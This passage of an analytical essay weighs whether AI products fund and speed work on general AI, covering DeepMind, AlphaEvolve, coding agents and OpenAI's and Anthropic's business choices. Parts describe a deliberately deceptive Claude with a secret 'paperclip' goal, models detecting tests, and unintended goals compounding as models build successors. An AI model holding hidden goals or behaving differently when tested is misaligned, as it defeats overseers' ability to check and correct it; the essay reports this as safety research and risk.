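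Hassabis encouraged this view, telling Bloomberg that DeepMind could provide a "huge saving in terms of cost". A few million dollars a year was not huge for Google, but an accountant could verify the saving, unlike any financial benefit from winning at Go. Evans and Gao also suggested in their post that the same technology might make power plants more efficient, reduce the energy and water used in making computer chips, and help factories produce more.

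A DeepMind team called DeepMind for Google applied the laboratory's research to its owner's products. Besides cooling, the laboratory's work for Google included a more natural voice for the Google Assistant, according to City A.M.'s *Google AI unit reports huge losses*, and better predictions of travel times on Google Maps, according to Thomson. When DeepMind's losses grew in 2018, its spokesperson responded by pointing to the progress of DeepMind for Google.

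It is much less clear whether the savings also persuaded Google's managers to keep funding DeepMind. Google bought DeepMind before the laboratory had any such products, and the losses Google accepted after 2016 were far larger than the value of the cooling project. Google would very likely have kept funding the laboratory without that project. Perhaps an early practical success helped DeepMind's supporters inside Google, but the public evidence for that is thin.

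Dependence on Google's money left DeepMind with little control over its own future. The founders resigned as directors of the UK company on 24 January 2014, and three new directors took office the same day, according to DeepMind's *Unaudited Abbreviated Accounts for the period ended 31 December 2013* (2014). Hassabis continued to run the laboratory. Its leaders later spent years seeking more legal independence from Google, but the talks failed in 2021. They had little to bargain with because DeepMind had no outside customers.

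Google has since brought the laboratory closer to its main business. Hassabis led the merged Google DeepMind until August 2026, when he handed day-to-day management to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who works in the United States. A former Google official quoted in Arab48's *تحول كبير في "غوغل ديب مايند" يعيد هيكلتها داخل "ألفابت"* (2026) saw this as the end of DeepMind's time as a more independent unit. According to the Financial Times, as relayed by Insider.gr's *Google*, the aim is to replace a culture of scientific research with a business built on AI products.

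Google's search business helps to pay for its work on general AI. Arab48 puts Google's net income for the previous year at $132 billion. Even if the cooling savings had grown tenfold since 2014, to between $40 million and $70 million a year, they would equal at most about 0.05 per cent of that income. Giving up the cooling system would therefore have almost no effect on what Google can spend on general AI. Advertising, cloud computing and AI subscriptions bring in far more, so each deserves a separate test of how much it helps to fund that work.

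## Does a money-saving product bring general AI closer?

A product that earns too little to fund a laboratory can still help with the laboratory's technical work. The cooling controller contributed very little to research on general AI, but coding agents contribute much more because their makers use them to build the next model.

### What the cooling work gave back

Evans and Gao's cooling algorithm was further from general AI than their description suggests. They called it "a general-purpose framework to understand complex dynamics" and wrote that data centres need "a general intelligence framework", but only the procedure was general. An engineer could follow it in a factory but would have to train new networks there, and DeepMind's researchers had to adapt even the procedure by hand for commercial buildings.

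The project used standard neural networks, so it gave researchers no new kind of model, and its records of pump speeds and water temperatures would not help anyone train a chatbot. The researchers gained experience of applying machine learning to real equipment, and they may have used some of it in later work. Cosmin Paduraru, who worked on the commercial cooling trials, is one of the many people Google DeepMind thanked in 2025 for helping with AlphaEvolve, a system that now speeds up the company's AI training. The connection is slight, and his contribution may have been unrelated to cooling.

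The controller also made computing a little cheaper. If electricity is about a tenth of the cost of computing, the estimated 1.6 per cent energy saving lowers that cost by about 0.16 per cent.

### AlphaFold

AlphaFold is much more important as science, but its technical link to general AI also looks weak. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) describes a network that takes the sequence of a protein's building blocks, compares it with related sequences from other species, and predicts the positions of the protein's atoms. The network learned mainly from structures that biologists had already determined in the laboratory.

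AlphaFold took more techniques from general AI research than it contributed. It relies on attention, a technique for weighing how much each part of an input matters to every other part, which had become popular through work on machine translation. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, added diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. The parts that DeepMind's researchers invented deal largely with the geometry of molecules and are of little use in a chatbot. DeepMind also got little practice at training very large models, because training AlphaFold 2 took only about eleven days on 128 cores of Google's AI chips.

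AlphaFold did bring DeepMind prestige. Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. This may have helped the laboratory recruit staff and keep its owner's support, but those effects are part of the motive link.

### AlphaChip and the dispute over its results

A narrow tool can have a stronger technical link to general AI if its one task is a step in making AI. AlphaChip, for example, arranges components on computer chips, including the Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) that Google uses to train its Gemini models.

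Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) introduced the method in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*. The system places the large blocks of a chip, such as its memory, one at a time. After placing them all, it receives a score that rewards short wires and penalises crowding, and over many attempts it learns to make layouts that score well. The researchers reported that in under six hours it could match or beat layouts that took human experts months.

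Other chip researchers doubted this. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues rebuilt the method as best they could from what Google had published and found that simulated annealing, a search technique from the 1980s, often did better. Igor Markov's *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024) objected that Google had released too little data for outsiders to check its claims. In *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied that Kahng's team had skipped pre-training, in which the system is first trained on other chips, and had used far less compute than the original work. They added that Google had used AlphaChip in three generations of TPUs.

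AlphaChip is probably useful to Google's engineers, since Google is unlikely to keep using a tool that makes its chips worse. But its contribution to AI depends on how much better it is than the best alternative, which outsiders can't measure while the chip designs are secret. The published comparisons also concern properties of the layout, such as wire length, and reducing wire length by 5 per cent doesn't make training 5 per cent cheaper.

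Investors seem to expect more from the idea. Goldie and Mirhoseini later founded Ricursive, which raised $300 million in 2026 to make AI tools for designing AI chips, according to The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*.

### AlphaEvolve and the value of 1 per cent

AlphaEvolve searches for better computer programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that a person gives it instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is a program that scores each attempt. Gemini models then propose changes to the code, the evaluator scores the new versions, and the system keeps the best ones for the models to change further. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection.

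Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports several improvements to Google's own computing:

- AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The rule recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing resources that would otherwise go to waste.
- It removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, and Google put the new circuit into a forthcoming TPU.
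- It sped up one kernel, a small and heavily used piece of code, by 23 per cent, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent.

The gap between 23 per cent and 1 per cent arises because the kernel is only a small part of training:

time saved = share of time spent on the step × (1 − 1 ÷ speed-up)

Making the kernel 1.23 times as fast cuts its running time by about 19 per cent. If this shortened the whole training run by 1 per cent, the kernel must have taken up about 5 per cent of the run's original time. Even an infinitely fast kernel would therefore have shortened the run by only about 5 per cent.

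A 1 per cent saving on a $1 billion training run is worth about $10 million. A laboratory may well spend that money on more training, which would give it about 1 per cent more compute for the same budget. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train frontier models was growing four to five times a year. Even at the lower rate, compute grows by 1 per cent in less than three days. A laboratory would need about 69 successive 1 per cent savings to halve the cost of a training run.

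The table puts the savings on a common scale, again supposing that electricity is a tenth of the cost of computing.

| Improvement | Where it applies | Value per $1 billion of computing |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling controller | Computing in Google's data centres | $1.6 million |
| AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule | Google's computing worldwide | $7 million |
| AlphaEvolve's faster kernel | Gemini training | $10 million |

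AlphaEvolve's savings are several times larger than the cooling controller's but still modest. Its effect on engineers' time may matter more. Google DeepMind says work on a kernel used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published a year later, reports that AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for managing cached data, a job that had taken people months. Google now regularly uses it in designing the next generation of TPUs.

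These are Google's own figures for successes it chose to publish. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time, and it omits the number of failed searches and the compute they used. It includes a much larger gain at Klarna, a payments company, which doubled the training speed of one of its largest models. Google's engineers had probably left less to improve in Gemini, much as they had in their cooling plants.

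AlphaEvolve is also a product. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a private preview for Google's cloud customers in December 2025, and Google made it generally available in July 2026. One customer, FM Logistic, used it to plan delivery routes that were 10.4 per cent more efficient. But by May 2025, before AlphaEvolve had any customers, Google had already been running the scheduling rule in its data centres for more than a year. Google would have had those improvements even if it had never sold the tool, so they are poor evidence that selling products speeds up research.

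### When the product is the general system

A company that sells a language model such as Claude or Gemini is selling the general system itself. When engineers make the model better at customers' work, they are usually doing capabilities work directly, without having to adapt a method from a product for use in research. Amodei said in 2025 that most of Anthropic's revenue came from companies that used its models in their own products, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei*.

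The link is stronger for coding products, because AI researchers write a lot of software. A coding agent is a language model that can edit files, run programs and correct its own mistakes without a person's input at each step. Anthropic sells one called Claude Code, and its staff use Claude to write much of the software for developing later versions of Claude.

By Anthropic's own account, its engineers now write little code. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code merged into the company's codebase before the preview of Claude Code in February 2025, and more than 80 per cent by June 2026. Fortune (2026) adds that engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Mint reports still higher figures from Anthropic's prospectus: Claude wrote 90 per cent of contributions to the codebase in September 2026, and the average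 engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Other laboratories report the same trend. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed.

All these figures are self-reported. American law makes a company liable for false statements in a prospectus, which is some reason to believe Anthropic's latest figures, but they also help it sell its shares and coding tools. The 90 per cent and the 45-fold increase probably count different things. If both counted lines of code, the average engineer would still be typing a tenth of the new total, or 4.5 times as much code as in 2024, which is hard to believe when Claude is writing the rest.

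More code isn't the same as faster research, in any case. A program can be longer than it needs to be, and researchers also have to choose questions, wait for experiments and interpret the results. The reasoning about the kernel applies here too. If coding takes up a share *c* of research time and becomes *k* times as fast, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *c* + *c* ÷ *k*)

| Share of research time spent coding | Coding 8 times as fast | Coding 45 times as fast |
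|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 80% | 3.3 times | 4.6 times |

If coding was half the work, going from 8 times to 45 times as fast barely changes the overall speed. The table tends to overstate the gain because it treats the amount of code as a measure of speed. But it also assumes that AI helps only with coding, so it would understate the gain if agents also planned experiments and analysed the results. Even working 1.2 times as fast would matter far more to a laboratory than a 1 per cent saving on one training run, so coding agents have the strongest technical link to general AI of all these products.

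### "Closing the loop"

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the company's use of AI into stages. Until 2023 people wrote the code. They then copied short pieces from chatbots, and from 2025 they used agents that could edit whole files. Today's agents run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. In the next stage, "Closing the loop", which Anthropic dates "20XX?", agents would build and train models themselves. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes Jack Clark as saying that each version of Claude could then build the next "without human involvement", which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

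The idea is also part of Anthropic's pitch to investors. The company filed its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. In his newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that closing the loop is the core business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Other companies have raised money for the same purpose. The Information reports that Recursive Superintelligence raised $650 million and Inherent $50 million.

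Anthropic says in its prospectus that using AI in its own research may make its models' capabilities advance faster than its safeguards, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. In an updated filing, the company admitted that while using AI to develop models, staff had failed to notice jumps in ability until development was complete, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. Anthropic also warns that unintended goals "could compound as the models build their successors" until people lose control of them, The Information reports.

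The same research could also speed up safety work, but capabilities work appears to get most of the benefit for now. In *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, The Indian Express reports that Anthropic says it gave safety 12 per cent of the compute for AI-driven research in a sample week in July. That was twice safety's 6 per cent share of the compute for all AI research.

According to Inc. Russia, Anthropic also promises to keep people involved in developing its models even if it becomes possible to automate the work completely. The company may write this promise into its safety policy. The promise's effect would depend on what those people do. A team that checks every experiment would slow development much more than one person who approves the finished model, though both would technically count as involvement. If Anthropic really expects to lose to its rivals unless it automates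 the work completely, it will be under pressure to choose the form of involvement that slows it less.

A plan in a prospectus shows what a company is trying to do, but it doesn't prove that the plan will work, and Anthropic said in June that it had not yet reached recursive self-improvement. Still, a company that adopts this plan can hardly call its coding agent a side business with no bearing on general AI.

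### Why companies make tools broader and more autonomous

Companies have an economic reason to prefer one general system to many narrow ones. Suppose a general model costs $1 billion to develop and a narrow system for one task costs $5 million. The general model is cheaper to develop once it can replace more than 200 narrow systems, and each further task it can do adds customers at little extra cost. Companies can still have reason to choose narrow systems where they are more accurate or cheaper to run, but a general model has a huge potential market. In its prospectus, Anthropic effectively puts that market at $40 trillion, its estimate of the value of the world's knowledge work in 2025, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*.

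Autonomy saves money in a different way, by removing the person who must approve every step. Some people have proposed keeping AI safe by building only "tool AIs", which give advice and leave people to act on it. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen (2016) argues that companies will find it hard to stop at tools, because human approval is slow and expensive and a competitor who removes it will have an advantage. Gwern also argues that agents become better at the work itself, since a system that can choose its own experiments and decide how to use its computing time will learn more than one that passively receives data.

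Google's cooling project supports both arguments. Google gave the cooling-plant system direct control because checking its recommendations took operators too much effort. The server-floor controller learned more from deliberate experiments than from ordinary records. But the cooling-plant system still only ran cooling plants after it became more autonomous, so pressure to remove the human step doesn't by itself lead to general AI.

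### Could specialised services do the work?

Eric Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence: Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence* that society could instead get the benefits people expect from general AI through a large collection of services, each with a limited task. One might design proteins and another might translate documents. Some would develop new services, so the collection could keep widening its range. Drexler accepts that AI will automate much of AI research, but he denies that this requires a single agent with long-term goals of its own.

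AlphaFold is good evidence for Drexler's view, because it does work of great scientific value and can't do anything else. AlphaEvolve partly fits his view. People choose its problems and write its evaluators, and its results include better specialised tools. Google DeepMind says that AlphaEvolve improved a model that corrects errors in DNA sequencing. It also says that AlphaEvolve improved a model for electricity grids, which now finds a workable solution in more than 88 per cent of cases, up from 14 per cent.

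AlphaEvolve's design counts against Drexler, though. Its predecessor, AlphaTensor, was a specialised network that looked for faster ways to multiply grids of numbers. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that AlphaEvolve uses general language models instead. It still beat AlphaTensor at this task, finding a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. For grids of that size, AlphaTensor had found improvements only in binary arithmetic. Google DeepMind also applied AlphaEvolve to more than 50 open problems in other areas of mathematics, and says it improved on the best known solution in about 20 per cent of cases.

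So far, Gwern's predictions about what companies would build have been more accurate than Drexler's. The leading laboratories have put most of their effort into general models and are giving them longer tasks with less supervision. Drexler may still be right that specialised services could do most of the useful work. But when a general model is the quickest way to make a good specialised tool, even customers who want only that tool have a reason to pay for the general model.

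## Why did OpenAI and Anthropic decide to sell products?

Google owned DeepMind and funded its work. OpenAI and Anthropic had no such owner, and both came to believe they needed products to pay for work on general AI. OpenAI took more than four years to reach that view. Anthropic's seven founders had all worked at OpenAI, and they set up a company rather than a charity.

### How OpenAI went from donations to products

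OpenAI started in late 2015 as a non-profit. Two of its founders, Greg Brockman and Sam Altman, planned to raise $100 million, but Elon Musk told them to announce $1 billion "to avoid sounding hopeless" and promised to cover whatever others didn't give. According to OpenAI (2024), the non-profit received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, which together is about a seventh of the announced sum. OpenAI published these figures, along with some of Musk's emails, after Musk sued it, so it had a reason to choose the ones that helped its case.

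The donations exceeded the founders' original target, but by then the target was far too low. In early 2017 OpenAI's leaders began calculating how much compute general AI might need and concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year. They give no details of the calculation, but OpenAI's *AI and compute*, from 2018, helps explain why the figure was so large. The compute used in the largest training runs was growing about tenfold a year, and the hardware for such a run already cost millions of dollars. If spending had grown at the same rate, the cost of the hardware would have risen from, say, $5 million to $5 billion in three years. Better chips would have reduced the cost, but probably not to an amount that donors would pay.

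OpenAI also pointed out in that analysis that most neural-network computing was used to run finished models, not to train new ones. Companies with many users could therefore switch some of their chips from running models to training them, or afford to buy far more chips. OpenAI had no product, so it had no such chips to switch.

In late 2017 OpenAI's founders agreed to create a for-profit company but could not agree on who would run it. Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive, and he withheld his funding during the talks. Reid Hoffman, another donor, covered salaries. In February 2018 Musk forwarded someone else's email proposing that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow", and called the idea "exactly right". Tesla's car business would have paid for OpenAI much as Google's advertising paid for DeepMind. Musk left later that month,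 and in December he wrote that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough.

In March 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company under the non-profit's control. Investors could earn a return up to a limit, and anything above it would go to the non-profit. For the first investors, the limit was 100 times what they invested.

Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. When it announced the deal, OpenAI (2019) said the most obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, but that this "would mean changing our focus". OpenAI said it would license some of its technology to Microsoft instead. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology, and that the point of licensing was to fund work on general AI.

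Less than eleven months later, OpenAI launched a product, an application programming interface (API) that let other companies' software send text to OpenAI's models and get text back. OpenAI (2020) explained in an accompanying Q&A that commercial products were one way to have "enough funding to succeed".

OpenAI didn't say why it had changed its mind, but the two announcements suggest a reason. In 2019 it wrote that building an AI system still took a lot of manual engineering for each task, so a product would have meant picking a task, such as sorting customer complaints, and moving researchers on to it. GPT-3, the language model behind the API, could attempt almost any task in English after seeing a few examples, so OpenAI could sell the model it had already built for research and let customers find the uses. It said that the API had "pushed us to sharpen our focus on general-purpose AI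 technology".

Money must have mattered too. GPT-3 was very expensive to run, and Microsoft's $1 billion would not have covered even one year of the spending OpenAI thought it would need. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT launched, Microsoft (2023) announced that it would invest several billion dollars more. Under the new agreement, each company could sell the resulting technology independently.

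### Why Anthropic took the same route

Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI seems to have contributed to the split that led to Anthropic. Contrary Research cites a report that Anthropic's founders left after disagreements over OpenAI's direction following the deal, and quotes a remark that anyone who receives $1 billion has to "generate a return". Jack Clark and Chris Olah, who both left, had worried about "industrial capture", meaning business interests taking over the direction of research. Dario Amodei attributed the split to concerns about safety.

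The founders then built a company that had raised $141 billion by June 2026. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, a 2023 profile, describes their reasoning that a company can't lead on safety through theory and papers alone, and has to build advanced models itself. Such models cost far more than OpenAI's donors had given, so the company needed investors and customers. Amodei also told Big Technology in 2025 that he hoped the company's size would help him affect the industry's direction.

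Anthropic gives investors much the same explanation in a draft of its 2026 prospectus. The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril* reports that the company says it must make AI more powerful to make it safer, and that only AI can confront some of the threats AI creates.

The argument that selling products serves safety depends on five premises:

1. Somebody will build general AI whether or not this company does.
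2. The world is safer with a careful developer at the front than without one.
3. Safety research needs the newest models.
4. Some of the revenue from products will go to safety.
5. Selling products won't change what the company is trying to do.

OpenAI's leaders have used parts of this argument as well, though they talk more about spreading the benefits of AI.

### Will somebody build it anyway?

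The first premise was reasonable when Anthropic began in 2021, because DeepMind and OpenAI both had rich backers and no intention of stopping. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still describes a world with many actors able to build powerful AI. He argues that the chance of disaster depends on whether developers build AI and also on how they train it, what safeguards they add and whether they are willing to hold it back. He therefore rejects the comparison of AI to a roll of the dice with fixed odds.

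The premise that other laboratories would carry on anyway is partly self-fulfilling, though. Musk wanted OpenAI to be a "counterweight to Google", and when he left he said he would build a competitor at Tesla. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started another laboratory. Each newcomer could truthfully say that the others would carry on without it, but by adding to their number it gave the next one more reason to say the same.

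"Anyway" is also vague about timing. Without Anthropic, general AI might still arrive, but later, and people who worry about losing control of it would value the extra months or years. Nobody can measure that delay, but Amodei called in September 2026 for the whole industry to slow down, so he evidently doesn't think the date is fixed.

Even if the premise is true, it is no argument against a halt that would bind every laboratory.

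### Is a careful developer at the front better than none?

One company's caution does little good if its rivals release dangerous models, so a careful developer needs its rivals to adopt its practices or governments to require them by law.

Anthropic's best evidence that rivals copy its safety practices is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it should have in place as its models become more capable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published frameworks with a similar structure. Dubach, in *Two Anthropics*, doubts that this proves much, because large laboratories facing the same regulatory pressure might have developed similar policies independently. He adds that rivals have less reason to copy a company once it competes seriously with them for revenue and contracts.

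The evidence on laws is also mixed. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* covers a dispute between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, an AI-policy advocate, about what the company really stands for. Amodei lists choices that required sacrifices from Anthropic, including its positions on SB 53, a Californian AI safety law, and on controls on exports to China. He also mentions very strict filters on biological questions, a delay to its Mythos model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these choices required sacrifices, though he thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them.

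Calvin's list includes a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress. The draft would have replaced significant parts of state AI law with federal rules that, in Calvin's view, made it very hard for the government to block a dangerous system. Mowshowitz found it stronger in some ways than an existing bill and weaker in others, and doubted that it was clearly better than passing nothing. A successful company may well gain influence over the rules, but it won't necessarily use it to make them stricter.

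The main drawback of this strategy is that it speeds up AI development, because a company that stays at the frontier also helps to advance it. Anthropic invited METR, a non-profit that assesses AI models, to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that the company was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year before. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, replied that he had reached many of the same conclusions, although it was hard to say exactly how much AI was contributing.

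Outsiders can't fully check this finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. McCandlish said that publishing it would risk showing other developers how to go faster. That is a sensible reason to redact, and inviting METR showed the openness one would hope for from a careful developer. But if McCandlish is right, Anthropic's work has produced knowledge that would speed up the race if it leaked.

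The second premise is therefore more convincing for a company that keeps up with its rivals than for one that sets the pace. According to Calvin, Anthropic has said that "you can't do safety from second place". A company that believes this has a reason to speed up whenever a competitor catches up.

### Does safety research need the newest models?

Vox describes a 2023 experiment that shows why theory isn't enough. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, was working on a deliberately deceptive version of Claude. Its public goal was to give helpful answers, but it was secretly meant to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible. Hubinger wanted to know whether the standard training with human feedback would remove the secret goal.

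Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, warned Hubinger not to assume that the deception would survive training, which might always destroy it simply because it was inefficient. Hubinger replied that if it did disappear, his team might not have tried hard enough to produce it. They could only find out by building deceptive models, and a result from a weak model might not hold for a strong one.

Some problems may not appear in weak models. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic warns in its draft prospectus that a model may detect when it is being tested, and that unexpected abilities may emerge in training and go unnoticed until after release. Researchers can hardly study how a model recognises tests if they only have models too weak to recognise them.

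Safety researchers need access to advanced models, but they don't always have to work for the company that builds them to get it. In 2020 OpenAI let a small number of academic researchers study the models behind its API. METR's staff saw test scores for Anthropic's unreleased models and interviewed the company's researchers. But outsiders need the company's permission, and an experiment like Hubinger's involves retraining the model, so safety researchers still have an advantage inside a laboratory.

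The third premise is a good reason to work near the frontier but a poor reason to push it forward, because there would still be a frontier if it moved more slowly. If every laboratory had advanced at half the speed, safety researchers would have had twice as long to study each generation of models before the next one arrived.

### Does the revenue go to safety?

OpenAI said in 2020 that sales would help pay for its "ongoing AI research, safety, and policy efforts". It is hard to establish how much of the money goes to safety. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic gives no figure for its spending on safety research in its draft prospectus, and warns that this research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled staff.

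The best available figure is that Anthropic gave about 6 per cent of its AI research compute to safety in its sample week. The week ran from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment, interpretability and evaluations as examples of what counted as safety. Alignment means making a model pursue the goals its developers intend, and interpretability is the study of how a model works internally.

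Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports safety's share of research as a range of 6 to 12 per cent, but the two figures are shares of different totals. Safety made up 12 per cent of AI-driven research and 6 per cent of all research, including the agents' work, so its share of the remaining research must have been below 6 per cent.

We can turn the share into a rough sum of money. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If the sample week was typical, and if all of this counted as research, then:

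safety compute ≈ 6% × $5.93 billion ≈ $360 million in six months

This would be about 4 per cent of the company's total spending on compute in that period and about 2 per cent of its revenue. The company would have spent nearly $16 on compute for other research and development for every dollar it spent on compute for safety. Critics can fairly say that customers are mostly paying for capabilities, but $360 million is more than two and a half times all the donations that OpenAI's non-profit reported receiving. A charity devoted to AI safety would struggle to raise $360 million in six months.

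Compute isn't a full measure of a company's effort. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic calls its figures conservative, and that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power. Safety research also tends to need less compute than training a large frontier model, so a company could have a fifth of its researchers working on safety and still report using only 6 per cent of its compute for it.

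The figure might also be too high because some work that counts as safety also makes models more capable, as human feedback did. It covers a single week, which can't show a trend and might have fallen during a lull in training or at its height. Outsiders have not yet checked the number, though Anthropic promises in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to let independent evaluators monitor such figures. The company also says it would expect the numbers to shift if laboratories coordinated their pace, which suggests that competition partly determines the current split.

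In July 2023 OpenAI promised a much larger share, pledging 20 per cent of the compute it had secured so far to a new team working on the control of superintelligent AI. It planned to spread this compute over four years, so the team's share of the total would have shrunk as OpenAI bought more chips. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote publicly that his team had at times struggled to get compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

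OpenAI's record since then has been better in some respects. It paused some training in 2026, and in November it published figures on its models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the figures would show competitors more clearly where the company stood, but that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this. Ajeya Cotra of METR welcomed the step. But publishing data is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a fifth of one's compute, and it doesn't replace the research that the disbanded team was meant to do.

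### Does selling products change the aim?

In 2019 OpenAI worried that a product would distract it from general AI. That didn't happen, because its best product turned out to be an early version of what it was trying to build. Both companies still aim at general AI, but they have relaxed some of the conditions they once set themselves.

In 2020 OpenAI reviewed each customer's application before it could go live. It thought applications were especially easy to misuse if they let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt. ChatGPT is an application of that kind, and by 2024 hundreds of millions of people used its free version every day. OpenAI may have learned from experience that the risk was smaller than it had feared, or that it could manage it in other ways. But it also had a strong commercial reason to reach the same conclusion, and outsiders can't easily tell whether that reason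 or experience mattered more.

Anthropic has also loosened its rules. Calvin points out that the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the commitment to slow or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. The company tells investors that new models drive its revenue and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to remain competitive. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (thezvi), Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that, apart from admitting outside evaluators, Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. But *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express) reports that the company has delayed some training over security concerns, so commercial pressure doesn't always keep it from slowing down.

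Anthropic's main defence against that pressure is its ownership structure. The founders hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters, however many shares the public buys, so shareholders who wanted a risky model released sooner could not outvote them. The company warns investors that its governance may lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests.

This structure protects Anthropic from its investors, but it depends heavily on the founders. In 2023 Vox reported that the founders were ceding control of the board to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of experts with only a limited financial interest in the company's success. According to Mowshowitz, the trust will still choose most of the directors, but the founders and employees together can overrule it. If the founders began to put growth ahead of safety, the trust might not be able to stop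 them.

Some critics think that has already happened. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Anthropic's real mission is to develop advanced AI for commercial and strategic reasons. It urges the company's staff to reconsider working on capabilities or to demand much stronger governance. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused AI companies in general of "gambling with our lives", Ghaffary reports. Amodei has admitted to Fortune that Anthropic struggles to balance its safety mission with commercial pressure, according to Dubach.

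Outsiders can't infer the founders' motives from the decision to sell products, because a company that cared mainly about safety and believed the five premises would seek the same frontier models, revenue and political influence as one that cared mainly about money. They would behave differently only when safety was expensive. Anthropic accepted real costs when it delayed Mythos and turned away Chinese customers. It had also promised to stop on its own, which could have cost it far more, but it withdrew that promise before it had to keep it.

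## Do product sales now pay for the research?

Anthropic's product sales nearly pay for its research. In the first nine months of 2026, its revenue covered 96 per cent of its operating costs, including research. OpenAI earns less and loses far more, so it relies more on investors. Both companies have also agreed to buy much more compute than their current sales can cover, so their future research depends partly on sales they have not yet made.

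### Where a customer's money goes

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay roughly in proportion to how much they use Claude. The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026) puts the share at 83 per cent for the first half of 2026. Many customers can stop whenever they like.

Anthropic pays for the computing needed to answer each request, as well as for staff, marketing and distribution. It can spend the remaining revenue on research and on training new models. When that isn't enough, investors make up the difference because they expect later models to sell.

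Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express. Subtracting Tom's Hardware's estimate of at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use leaves at most about $3 billion for serving customers. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026) adds that sales, marketing and distribution took 19 per cent of revenue. Together these figures give a rough account of the half-year, with the cost of everything else found by subtraction:

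| First half of 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.3 |
| Compute for serving customers | at most 3.0 |
| Sales, marketing and distribution | 3.1 |
| Compute for training, research and internal use | at least 5.9 |
| Everything else, including most staff | 4.9 |
| Operating loss | 0.7 |

Of every dollar customers paid, Anthropic spent about 19 cents on the compute to serve them and another 19 cents on selling. That left just over 60 cents for research and everything else. If the company had spent nothing on compute for training, research and internal use, and sales had stayed the same, it would have made an operating profit of about $5.2 billion. The products were therefore profitable, and Anthropic spent slightly more than that profit on building new models.

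### How Anthropic's losses shrank

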